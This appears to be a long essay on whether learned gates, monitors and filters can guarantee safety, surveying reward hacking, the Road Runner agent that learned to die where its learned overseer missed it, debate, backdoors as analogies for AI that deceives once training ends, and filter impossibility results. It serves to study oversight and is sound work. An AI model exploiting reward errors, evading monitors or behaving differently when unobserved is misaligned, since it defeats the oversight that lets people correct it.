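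According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, the value of a detection signal depends on whether training optimises against it or whether it serves as a fixed filter or as evidence in a later investigation. The gate in the example is fixed, but its refusals affect the reward, so training still selects answers that pass. A second gate that only alerted staff would put no such pressure on the chatbot. Some pressure would return if staff restarted training after each alarm until one version raised none.

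### How much error a long plan can tolerate

A more accurate simulator leaves less to exploit, but small errors can still matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies, or rules for choosing actions, that the model and the real environment rank in opposite orders. Write J for a policy's expected total reward. Exploitation then means that

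J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the set of policies allows small adjustments in every direction, unless the model and reality rank all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value. If the rankings differ, a small change to some policy raises its value in the model and lowers its value in reality, or the reverse, and the policies before and after that change form the pair. The result still holds if only nearly optimal policies are considered.

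The disagreement may be tiny, however, and the theorem doesn't show that training will find it. The paper therefore also asks when the two can disagree by more than some amount c in both directions. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let d be the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction and reality for any state and action. No such disagreement is possible if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

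H = [(1 + c) + √((1 − c)² + 4c/d)] / 2

With c = 1 and d = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires d = 0.0001, a hundredfold reduction in error for about nine times the horizon. The bound is tight, so a better proof can't relax it. Like MOReL's idealised gate, the bound depends on the worst error anywhere, which an average over test inputs can't establish. The results apply only to environments with finitely many states and actions.

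### A learned overseer in Road Runner

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports the clearest early test of a learned screen inside a training loop. The researchers trained agents on three Atari games while a person watched every frame for about four and a half hours. Whenever an agent was about to do something the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these interventions, and it replaced the person for the rest of training. They set its threshold to catch as many catastrophes as possible, which meant it also blocked some harmless actions.

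The Blocker differs from a coverage gate because it classifies actions by whether they are dangerous, not whether they are familiar. But it simulates a human overseer, and the agent chooses the Blocker's inputs.

The catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. The Pong version also worked on several agents it hadn't been trained on, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But that agent had learned to seek the zone before the Blocker was introduced, so its failure to enter is weaker evidence than if it had tried to learn a way past the Blocker and failed.

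Road Runner was the harder test because the agent could raise its score by causing a catastrophe. The researchers forbade losing a life on the first level, but an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of that level and scores more than it would on the second. An early Blocker kept the death rate very low until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The position looked unlike others in the game, which is presumably why the Blocker missed it.

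The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. This reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is a fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight but still about 1,000 deaths per 10 million frames. Since a short clean-up helped so much, part of the original weakness came from the data rather than from a general limit on learned overseers. But someone had to notice the exploit first, and a test that ended after 15 million frames would have missed it.

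Human labour limited how far the researchers could extend the method. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 involved an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such examples, which comes to just over four hours of labour. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one frame in 100,000 involved an attempt, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. The researchers couldn't remove the Blocker either, because the agent periodically forgot the penalty and never stopped its attempts altogether while it was learning.

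### Ensembles of reward models

Results from language-model training are similar. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined the scores of several reward models, both to train a language model and to choose among its finished answers. These ensembles did better than single reward models. They helped more when their members had been pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text) than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. But the language model could still exploit even the better ensembles in some ways, because every member made similar mistakes.

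Training against an ensemble makes the shared error b(x), from the discussion of ensemble scores, more important. Suppose five models each wrongly approve 5% of bad answers, and a company rewards an answer in training only if all five approve it. If their errors were independent, about three bad answers in ten million would pass. If a shared error made all five approve the same 1% of bad answers, at least 1% would pass, and training would make those answers more common. The ensemble blocks bad answers that only some of its members approve, so the remaining exploitation comes from errors they all share.

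Later work gives little reason to expect that adding more models will solve the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors on the answers that optimisation reaches. It also describes a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving trained ensembles of language reward models on resampled data. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, which they attributed partly to all the members starting from the same pretrained model. Asking people about the examples the models disagreed on most worked no better than asking about random ones. The company might therefore learn no more from sending the panel the most disputed questions than from sending a random sample.

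*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative initial training amplified reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward, when reasoning models later learned online. Many methods that learn from fixed data are conservative in that they keep a system close to the behaviour in those data, and researchers often assume that this makes later training safer. The reward hacking involved answers unlike the reward models' training data. In these experiments, an ensemble of three small reward models supplied both the reward and the uncertainty measure, so a shared mistake could raise the reward without raising the uncertainty measure.

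Monitoring a whole batch of answers seems more promising than judging each one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures how far each answer's representation lies from those of answers given before reinforcement learning, adjusting for how widely the earlier ones spread in each direction. It then calculates the share of answers so distant that a bell-shaped distribution would produce them less than 1% of the time. If that share rose from about 1% before training to 20%, the company would have good reason to stop training the chatbot, even if it couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The method would miss exploitation that left the representations similar to the earlier ones.

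Simulated users present the same problem over a whole conversation. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) points out that language models simulating users may agree with an agent's mistakes, so an agent trained with them can learn to please the simulator without completing the task. *MIMESIS* (2026) therefore recommends judging a user simulator by how well agents trained with it perform elsewhere, as well as by its resemblance to people. In eight environments, agents trained with its purpose-built simulator did better than agents trained with the general-purpose GPT-5.5 under all nine held-out user models. This is a useful test of whether an agent has learned the quirks of one simulator, but it can't rule out mistakes shared by all nine evaluators, since they were also simulators.

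### Training the simulator against the policy

Instead of refusing inputs where the simulator might be wrong, a developer can look for those inputs and correct the simulator. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat this as a game. One player chooses the policy whose value the simulator misjudges most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that gap:

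min over simulators M̂ of max over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

Here M is the real environment and V_π is the policy's expected discounted reward. Ordinary training minimises average prediction error on the data instead. The two aims can conflict. For example, a model with limited capacity may waste some of it predicting the static on a background television, even though the static doesn't affect the reward.

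Searching all policies directly is expensive, so the researchers first bound the gap by the simulator's average error on its data. Let d_π(s, a) be the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take action a in state s, and let d_data be the distribution of the data. If d_π ≤ κ · d_data everywhere, for every policy under consideration, then

largest value gap ≤ (γR / (1 − γ)) · κ · (average error on the data)

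where R is the largest reward and error means total variation distance. The coverage constant κ does much the same job as W. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, it equals 100 even if the policy and the data visit every state and action in the same proportions, because the discounted visits add up to 100. An average error of 0.0001 then allows a gap of 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 100. If a new policy visits some pair ten times as often as the data do, κ rises to 1,000 and the permitted gap to 9.9. If the data omit something the policy does, there is no bound.

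Dann and colleagues reduce this weakness by collecting new data where the simulator is wrong. A second network, the critic, learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, which gives an estimate of the error at each step. They then train a data-collecting policy with this error as its reward. They prove that the value gap for any policy is at most a constant times the highest total reward a data-collecting policy can get. They use the data this policy collects in the real environment for the next round of simulator training.

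In the first experiment, on five control tasks, the initial data under-represented difficult regions, such as those where a robot's foot touches the ground. The method reduced prediction error in those regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. Average error fell in four tasks but rose from 0.055 to 0.076 in Pendulum, where the simulator improved in the difficult region but got worse elsewhere. The comparison simulator learned only from the biased initial data, so these figures reflect both the game and the sampling of new places.

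A second experiment gave each method a million steps in the real environment. The comparison method used them on a policy that sought ordinary reward, and the new method on one that sought out errors. The researchers then trained fresh policies entirely inside each simulator, with no gate and no penalty for unfamiliar states. These policies came close to the best achievable real reward on all four tasks with the new method, but failed on three with the comparison method. This is strong evidence that the choice of data matters, at least on small tasks where the "real" environment is itself a program and mistakes do no harm.

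A robot would have to enter the states where its simulator was wrong, including some that a careful operator would avoid. The method also needs the freedom to choose where to sample, which a company with only a fixed log doesn't have. Dann and colleagues propose the same loop for reward models. They would train a policy against the current reward model, show its answers to people, add their corrections to the data and repeat. They haven't tested this version on language models. Each round would require more panel verdicts, and these would have to cover answers the reward model scored highly, since its exploitable errors are among them.

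Some errors may also be hard to find by sampling. In an online discussion of AI systems that generate training data for their successors, one participant worried that the current system would have to predict inputs from future adversaries, and suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and requesting new training data on them. Another replied that unpredictable inputs aren't a problem in themselves. If a system behaves well on its usual inputs but turns harmful on a new one, it must be able to tell the two apart, so the information needed to detect the new input exists inside it. The harder cases are inputs that a system can recognise but its testers can't produce, such as an order with a particular person's digital signature. For these, the second participant proposed changing the system's internals to what they would be if the signature check had succeeded, and observing what it does.

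That argument works for a deliberate change of behaviour, but not for ordinary mistakes. The company's model approves refund promises to private customers because it fails to distinguish them from promises to business customers, so its internal state may contain no warning for a gate to detect. The second participant accepted that not all such mistakes could be prevented.

### Questions chosen by trained debaters

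Debate, a proposed method for supervising advanced AI, raises the same problem with people in the simulator's place. Two AI systems argue about a question too difficult for a person to judge directly. Their argument breaks it into smaller questions, and human answers to some of these settle the dispute. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI considers in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* what happens if people answer some of the smaller questions consistently wrongly. His starting assumption is that

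people are wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from μ

but nobody knows which ones. The difficulty lies in choosing μ. It could be the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive, or the distribution induced by debaters that have learned to play well. These can be very different. Suppose ε is 0.1% under the natural distribution. Training could lead the debaters to ask strange questions that almost all fall within that 0.1%, so people could be wrong nearly every time while the assumption remained true. In terms of the earlier bound, W would be about 1,000 and the bound would be 100%.

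Developers can avoid this mismatch by measuring errors on the induced distribution, which they can sample by running the trained debaters. But they still have to assume that people answer the questions sampled from it accurately, and the distribution may change again if training continues.

Irving's protocol is designed to tolerate the errors without locating them. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob chooses a classifier that marks at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from μ as unreliable. If a person is asked a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace their answer with any other. The classifier works like a coverage gate designed by an opponent, but unlike the company's gate, it doesn't have to identify the real errors. Bob could have marked whichever questions people get wrong, so a case that survives his best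 choice also survives the actual mistakes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when such a case exists.

The protocol may also reject true statements. A commenter compared the human to an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any computer program will eventually stop. If μ covers all programs evenly, only a tiny fraction of them bear on a particular program. Bob can then overturn every relevant answer, and Alice loses unless she has a proof that doesn't need the device. The same could happen in a debate about one clause of a contract if the questions that bear on it make up less than ε of μ. The objection assumes that Bob chooses the classifier after seeing the main question.

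Choosing ε is also difficult, because many of the questions have no independent source of correct answers. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to compare ordinary answers with those from larger, more expert teams that take more time, which would give some evidence about ε if μ were known. Another is to raise ε until the debates stop making progress on useful work, then reduce it slightly. This second method picks roughly the most cautious ε that still allows useful work, so it provides no evidence that people's errors stay within that limit.

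A classifier that covers every possible question is also too large for Bob to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question needs classifying, Cliff decides whether to reject the human answer, and the protocol then restores the saved copy so that earlier questions can't influence later ones. The protocol checks that Cliff doesn't reject too often by testing it on questions drawn from μ. Alice and Bob both continue from the point where Cliff was saved, so both can anticipate its decisions.

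Cliff would have to decide in advance which of a vast number of possible questions to reject. Building up the set of rejected questions gradually during the debate might help, but different branches of the argument can raise overlapping questions, so there is no simple way to divide the allowed rejections among the branches. If the debaters also have limited computing power, the protocol could account only for sets of errors that they can describe efficiently. Irving's intuition is that a meaningful guarantee would still hold under those limits, but he isn't confident.

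## Why a learned gate gives no hard guarantee against a strong adversary

Irving's protocol needs a distribution on which people are mostly right. A hard guarantee needs no distribution, because it requires the simulator f to match the target f* on every input the gate accepts:

for every x, if the gate accepts x, then f(x) = f*(x)

With such a guarantee, the company wouldn't have to worry about a strong adversary, meaning a person or system that knows or can probe the gate and simulator and searches for false acceptances. The argument that a learned gate can't provide one has four premises:

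1. A useful gate accepts inputs that nobody has tested.
2. Nothing in the tests rules out that the simulator is wrong on some of them.
3. A strong adversary can find an input of this kind.
4. One is enough to do the harm.

If the gate accepts untested inputs, and the tests don't establish whether the simulator is right on them, the company can't guarantee that there are no false acceptances. The simulator may be right on every input the gate accepts, but the company can't know this from its tests. The guarantee would be missing even without an adversary, but whether that matters depends on the adversary's ability to find an error and the harm one error can do.

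### Accepting what nobody has tested

The company could avoid untested inputs by accepting only the exact questions on which the model has matched the panel. This gate would have no false acceptances as long as the panel didn't change its mind. But a simulator is useful only on questions the panel hasn't answered, because the company could store the panel's verdicts on the others and look them up.

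There are too many possible questions to test them all. Suppose a question has ten words, each from a list of 1,000 common ones. That allows 10³⁰ strings. If one in a trillion makes sense, 10¹⁸ questions remain. A gate that accepted only one in a million of these would still accept a trillion questions, and the company has tested at most 10,000 of them.

The exception is a simulator with few enough possible inputs to check them all. If the simulator saw only 20 yes/no attributes of each question, it would have about a million possible inputs, and a determined company could ask the panel about every one. But the attributes might leave out something that matters, such as whether the earphones had been opened.

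### What the tests leave open

For any untested question x₀ that the gate accepts, at least two different panels could have given exactly the verdicts the company recorded. Panel A agrees with the model on every question the gate accepts, and Panel B agrees on all of them except x₀. No calculation on those verdicts can show whether the company has Panel A, with which the gate makes no false acceptances, or Panel B, with which it makes one. Only a gate that refuses all untested questions would be safe with every panel consistent with the tests.

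Panel B is unrealistic, because real panels are fairly consistent and don't reverse themselves on one arbitrary question. If the company could state exactly how panels are consistent, and knew the statement was true, it could rule Panel B out. For example, if neither the panel nor the model ever changed its verdict within a certain distance of a tested question, the gate could safely accept everything within that distance of any tested question on which the two had agreed. Results that hold for arbitrary inputs start from assumptions like this. But the tests don't establish the assumption, and for text it is often false, since changing "before" to "after" in a question about returning opened goods can reverse the right answer.

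Statistical evidence doesn't provide a hard guarantee either. Suppose the trillion accepted questions were all equally likely. The 3,000 clean tests from earlier would limit the false acceptance rate to 0.1%, which still allows up to a billion false acceptances. To bring the limit below one in a trillion, the company would need about three trillion clean tests, three times as many as there are questions.

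Ordinary testing can also miss errors. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of agents on a grid game and on robot navigation without a map. They then used formal verification, which analyses a network mathematically instead of sampling its behaviour, to measure how much of the input space led to unsafe actions. The unsafe inputs were sometimes concentrated in small regions that a standard evaluation would be unlikely to find. These regions also moved unpredictably during training, so locating one version's errors may not help much in finding the next version's.

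Corsi and colleagues could make these measurements because they had written down what counted as unsafe. Even then, the basic verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on large networks in every case. The company also has no formula for the panel's verdicts, so it can't write down the property it would want to verify.

### Finding an error and using it

An adversary can learn from each refusal and each verdict and choose the next attempt accordingly, so it may find an error that random attempts would probably miss. If one accepted question in a million is a false acceptance, someone trying questions at random would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of finding one, and would have a 0.1% chance with 1,000 attempts. The Road Runner agent found the weak spot in its Blocker through trial and error, although it was only trying to get a higher score.

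Digital signatures show that a system can be secure without a hard guarantee in this sense. Some string of digits would pass the check as a forged signature, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computing. Cryptographers design signature schemes so that forging a signature would require solving a mathematical problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. A gate could in principle be safe in the same way, but nothing in its training makes its errors hard to find. Published detectors of manipulated inputs have often failed once researchers who knew about them tested them, as Tramèr notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021).

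Broader testing helps less when the adversary can adapt to the tests. Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) argues that many AI failures resemble ordinary bugs, which engineers can find by systematically covering the situations a system might meet. Its author, a leading advocate of such testing who helped create coverage-driven verification for computer chips, is much less confident that the method helps with strategic deception. A reader objected in the comments that for a sufficiently capable system, the only dimension of coverage that matters is whether the system is under evaluation. Tests can't easily cover that dimension, because a system being tested is already under evaluation.

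The author agreed that covering the behaviour of a fixed system is not enough against a fully formed adversary that can recognise when it is being measured and adapt, and said this is why control, such as monitoring and containment, is so important. The author still hopes to catch deception while it is forming. If it develops gradually during training, engineers could compare saved versions of the system on pairs of scenarios that differ only in their signs of oversight. This wouldn't work if deception appeared all at once, or if the early versions could already recognise the comparison as a test.

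The post also explains that when engineers stop finding failures, the remaining risk may be acceptable, or their tests may have stopped reaching new situations. A capable AI system may also be adapting to the tests. The same uncertainty would affect a gate. A month without observed failures is weaker evidence that the company's gate works if the questions come from a system that can recognise a test than if they come from ordinary customers.

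Whether one error is enough for an adversary depends on what the simulator controls. If the chatbot wrongly promises a £50 refund, the company loses £50. If a fraudster can repeat the question 1,000 times, or share it with 1,000 people, the company loses £50,000. Limits on attempts and on harm, such as a cap on refunds, can reduce the loss enough to make a gate worth having, but they are separate from the gate and don't remove its error. They help little when a single action, such as a surgical robot's wrong cut, is irreversible. Corsi and colleagues likewise found that a few adversarial inputs could have a major effect on an agent's safety.

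### A gate for the gate

The gate is meant to catch questions on which the model is unreliable, but it is a learned model too, so its decision about a new question is a prediction. As with the model, the evidence for that prediction is a set of test results. The company checked the gate on 1,000 held-out questions, all from the familiar distribution.

The company could add a second gate that checks whether a question resembles those on which the original gate worked. The second gate would need its own tests, and then perhaps a third gate to decide where those tests apply. It isn't necessary to follow this regress to infinity to see that it fails. Suppose the company uses k gates and accepts a question only if every gate does:

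G(x) = G₁(x) and G₂(x) and … and G_k(x)

Several learned gates used together form a single learned gate, G, whose tests are all the tests of its parts. If G accepts any untested question, the argument about the two panels applies to it unchanged. Adding gates can reduce false acceptances, though it also increases refusals, but it doesn't prove that there are no false acceptances.

The regress ends only at something that isn't learned. For example, a payment system that blocks every refund above £1,000 does so however the customer words the request, but if a language model has to read the amount from the conversation, the block depends on a learned model again. The panel also ends the regress, but only for the questions that reach it, which exclude any the gate wrongly accepts.

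### Detecting altered inputs

Part of the argument has a mathematical counterpart in Tramèr's work on adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs, such as photographs, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Tramèr proved that refusing an altered image and labelling it correctly are closely related tasks, although refusing seems easier.

A detector here is a classifier that may also refuse, so a simulator and its gate together count as one. Call it robust at distance ε on an ordinary input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or refuses. The theorem turns this detector into a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

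- If the detector accepts x̂, use the detector's label.
- If the detector refuses x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

If no such input exists, the classifier guesses, but this can't happen when x̂ is within ε/2 of an ordinary input on which the detector is robust. The original x is within range, and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input x′ instead, but then

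distance from x to x′ ≤ distance from x to x̂ + distance from x̂ to x′ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector's label for x′ is also correct.

For example, suppose all ordinary answers that deserve approval lie at 0 on a line, and all those that deserve rejection lie at 10. A gate accepts only answers within 1 of either point, and the model labels these correctly. Together, the gate and model are robust at distance 8, because an answer moved from 0 to anywhere up to 8 is either approved or refused, never wrongly rejected. If someone moves an answer from 0 to 4, the gate refuses it. But a search of everything within 4 of the moved answer finds only accepted answers between 0 and 1, all of which the model approves. The search therefore recovers the correct verdict, approval, without a refusal.

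The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at distance ε. Either conversion may take an impractical amount of computing, but neither needs new training data. Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing does. If so, a robust gate is unlikely to need much less data than a robust simulator would.

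Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied that there is a classifier, though a slow one, far more robust than any that had been built. In the examples below, detector accuracy is the share of images on which a detector is robust, calculated from its published results.

| Images | Allowed change | Claimed detector accuracy | Best classifier at half that change |
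|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.9 in total | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in total | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 in total | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 2/255 per pixel | 30% | 55% |

The claim for handwritten digits is especially implausible. A total change of 8.9 is greater than the average distance from one digit's image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could turn one digit into another. Only the claims in the last two rows did not exceed what classifiers had achieved. Most of the other detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapted to the detector. Proven results fitted the theorem much better. One detector was proved robust on 37% of CIFAR-10 images at a given distance, and a classifier was proved robust on 39% at half that distance.

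None of this proves that a robust gate is impossible, and one could be worth having because it avoids the slow search. The theorem covers only altered versions of ordinary inputs within a measured distance, so it doesn't apply to a question unlike any that customers ask. It is useful for checking ambitious claims. If the company claimed that no small rewording could get a wrong verdict past its gate, it would also be claiming to know how to build a simulator that handles rewordings half as large without refusing any.

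### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

Most coverage gates look for any unfamiliar input, not just altered copies of familiar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether this task can be learned from familiar data alone. They call it learnable if some training method's error approaches the best achievable error as the familiar data grow, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

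If there is no limit on what the unfamiliar inputs may be, a detector learned from any family that offers a real choice has no hard guarantee, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, if familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and unfamiliar ones between 1 and 3, the detector must decide how to classify inputs between 1 and 2, where both kinds occur.

| Share of future inputs that are unfamiliar | Error if the detector accepts the overlap | Error if it refuses the overlap |
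|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The training data contain only familiar inputs, so the data look the same in both rows. No method can choose correctly in both rows, however much such data it has.

Removing the overlap isn't always enough. The relevant theorem uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of yes/no rules is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the rules "approve refunds above £t", with one rule for each value of t, have a VC dimension of 1. Some rule approves any given refund and another rejects it, but no rule approves the smaller of two refunds and rejects the larger. Rules that each approve one range of amounts, with any limits, have a VC dimension of 2.

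A finite VC dimension usually means that a family of classifiers can learn from a limited number of labelled examples. But Fang and colleagues show that detection isn't learnable for such a family if it can flag any given input as unfamiliar and includes a rule that accepts infinitely many inputs. This is true even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. A family with VC dimension d can't produce every division of d + 1 inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, so for some divisions it will misclassify at least one input.

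With a large enough neural network, however, the task is learnable without overlap if the number of possible inputs is finite. It is also learnable under suitable conditions if unfamiliar inputs always stay at least a fixed distance from familiar ones, and a nearest-neighbour detector like the company's then eventually works. This gives the distance score some theoretical support when inputs arise naturally, but an adversary has an incentive to choose inputs closer than that fixed distance.

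Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, later proved similar limits for detectors that only have to rank inputs by familiarity, so the choice of threshold isn't the problem. They conclude that no one should expect a detector that works in all circumstances. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) considers a weaker standard of learning, called non-uniform, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Several negative results become positive under this standard, but detection can still be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap.

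These theorems concern average errors over distributions, and none includes an adversary. They also concern whether an input is familiar, not whether the simulator is right about it. The positive results limit only the average error, so they don't provide a hard guarantee. The impossibility results don't show that a gate will do badly on a particular stream of questions.

### When the adversary built the simulator

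An adversary who makes the simulator can plant an error instead of looking for one. Such an error is called a backdoor, and the input that activates it is the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe the contest between the maker and a gate as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function h from some family.
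2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a tampered function h′ from the same family. It must differ from h on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either h with an ordinary input or h′ with the trigger, with equal probability, and must tell which.

The defender can examine the function in full. If computing power is unlimited, the best probability of winning that the defender can secure is

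max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where d is the family's VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. A rare backdoor in a simple family is therefore easy to catch, and a common one in a flexible family is not.

If the family can produce every pattern of answers on some set of d inputs, an attacker can change the answer on one of them, affecting only 1/d of the inputs. The result is another pattern that the family produces just as naturally, so the defender has no reason to suspect it. If ε is far smaller than 1/d, a tampered function has to be unusual for the family. The defender can then take several small samples of the function's own answers and use each sample to predict the answer to the suspicious input. Most samples miss the tampered inputs, so a majority vote over the predictions usually recovers the clean answer. If the vote differs from the function's actual answer, the defender refuses the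 input.

The proof shows that the chance of failure is at most about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the bound is 0.15%. If d is a million, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Large neural networks are very flexible, which makes d large, but an attacker who needs only one trigger can make ε extremely small, so this result alone would leave the defender in a good position.

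That changes when the defender has limited computing power, because the exact voting method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any family that a computer can learn efficiently, and for some that it can't. But no fast defence exists for the family of all circuits of polynomial size, which covers roughly every function that a computer can evaluate in reasonable time. For this family, a fast defender can do hardly better than guess, even if the tampered function differs from the clean one on a single input, while a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win.

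This negative result depends on two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning programs can be scrambled so that no fast method can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a function like the one in their proof, although trained networks may be hard to understand in a less formal sense.

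The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger before the clean function, they could make the clean and tampered functions look exactly alike, and even an unlimited defender might have to guess. A strong adversary who controls the simulator's training may well have that choice. Even with a random trigger, the defence works only with high probability, which is not a hard guarantee.

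Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates in training and stops when it detects that training is over. They acknowledge that the analogy is weakest in how triggers are chosen, because such a system's triggers wouldn't be drawn at random. They also doubt defences that relearn the function, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

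Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that examine how a function reaches its answer. Their example is a decision tree, which reaches its answer by asking a series of yes/no questions about the input. A planted exception for a rare input needs many questions, whereas most random inputs need only a few. If inputs are uniformly random and the tree isn't too large, the defender can refuse any input that takes too many questions. The equivalent for a coverage gate would be to examine the simulator's internal workings as well as the input, but Christiano and colleagues say there are few examples of such defences so far.

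### Filters that are weaker than the model

Gates usually need much less compute than the models they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can put gates at a disadvantage. The paper considers a filter that screens prompts before a language model receives them. The filter's designer can try prompts on the model during development, but the running filter has no access to the model's internals. The filter must accept nearly all prompts from an innocent source and reject those that would make the model produce something harmful.

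One proof shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but can't be solved without a set amount of computing.

The theorem's requirement that innocent prompts be varied plays the same role as the premise that a useful gate accepts untested inputs. The theorem would not apply to a filter that accepted only a short list of known prompts, but such a filter would refuse almost all innocent prompts.

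Ball and colleagues extend the result to every polynomial-time filter, including filters more powerful than the model, if the model cooperates with the malicious user. They also show similar limits for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them and, when judging harm is itself difficult, for filters that check the model's outputs.

Ball and colleagues' theorem shows that some models defeat every fast filter, so no method of fast filtering works for all models. From this they conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, which is broader than what they prove. The theorem doesn't show that any model in use today is like this, and they admit that the one in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, as in the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, which cost more than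 $60 million. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a model.

If the company tried to escape the main theorem with a gate as powerful as its simulator, it would again have to decide which questions to trust the gate on, because a gate that understood questions as well as the simulator does would amount to a second simulator of the panel. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning. They raise a related objection to a proposal by Bengio and colleagues to use a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a guardrail for more autonomous systems, asking why anyone would use the untrusted system if the guardrail has to be just as capable.

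## Guarantees that hold for every input, and what they assume

The argument against a hard guarantee relies on two conditions: the gate accepts untested questions, and the company knows nothing about the panel except its recorded verdicts. If either condition fails, a guarantee can hold even for inputs an adversary chooses. But such guarantees usually either depend on an assumption that no test can confirm or ensure something weaker than a correct verdict.

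### Testing every input

A 16-bit channel can carry 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different messages, few enough to test them all. The company could replace its text box with a form that offers 64 product types, 16 reasons for writing, eight price bands, four periods since purchase and a checkbox for whether the customer has opened the product. Customers could complete it in 64 × 16 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 65,536 ways. At one verdict a minute, the panel could judge every completed form in about 1,100 hours, or 27 working weeks. The gate would then accept only the forms on which the model matched the panel, so an adversary could not find one that it accepted wrongly.

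This guarantee covers only what the form records. If a customer wears the earphones for a week and leaves the box unticked, the model will correctly predict the panel's verdict on a false description.

The company also has to keep the channel small. If the model retains the previous form, its verdict depends on 32 bits, and the panel would need more than 8,000 years of continuous work to judge all 4.3 billion pairs of forms. Even with 16 bits, a table of the 65,536 verdicts could replace the simulator.

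### Overseers who see only short messages

Most useful questions don't fit on a form, but a group might be able to answer a long question without any member reading all of it. Paul Christiano proposes a way to do this in *Universality and security amplification*. Overseers, who may be people or models that imitate them, split a question into simpler ones, pass these to other overseers and combine the answers, so each overseer sees only a simple message.

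The purpose is to protect overseers from attacks, which Christiano defines as sequences of messages that make an overseer stop cooperating. An attack might be a clever argument for sabotaging the work. Showing the argument to ten copies of the same overseer wouldn't help, because all ten would respond in the same way. But if every attack needs a complicated message, overseers who see only simple messages are safe.

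Christiano measures the complexity of a message Q by how unlikely someone would be to produce it at random:

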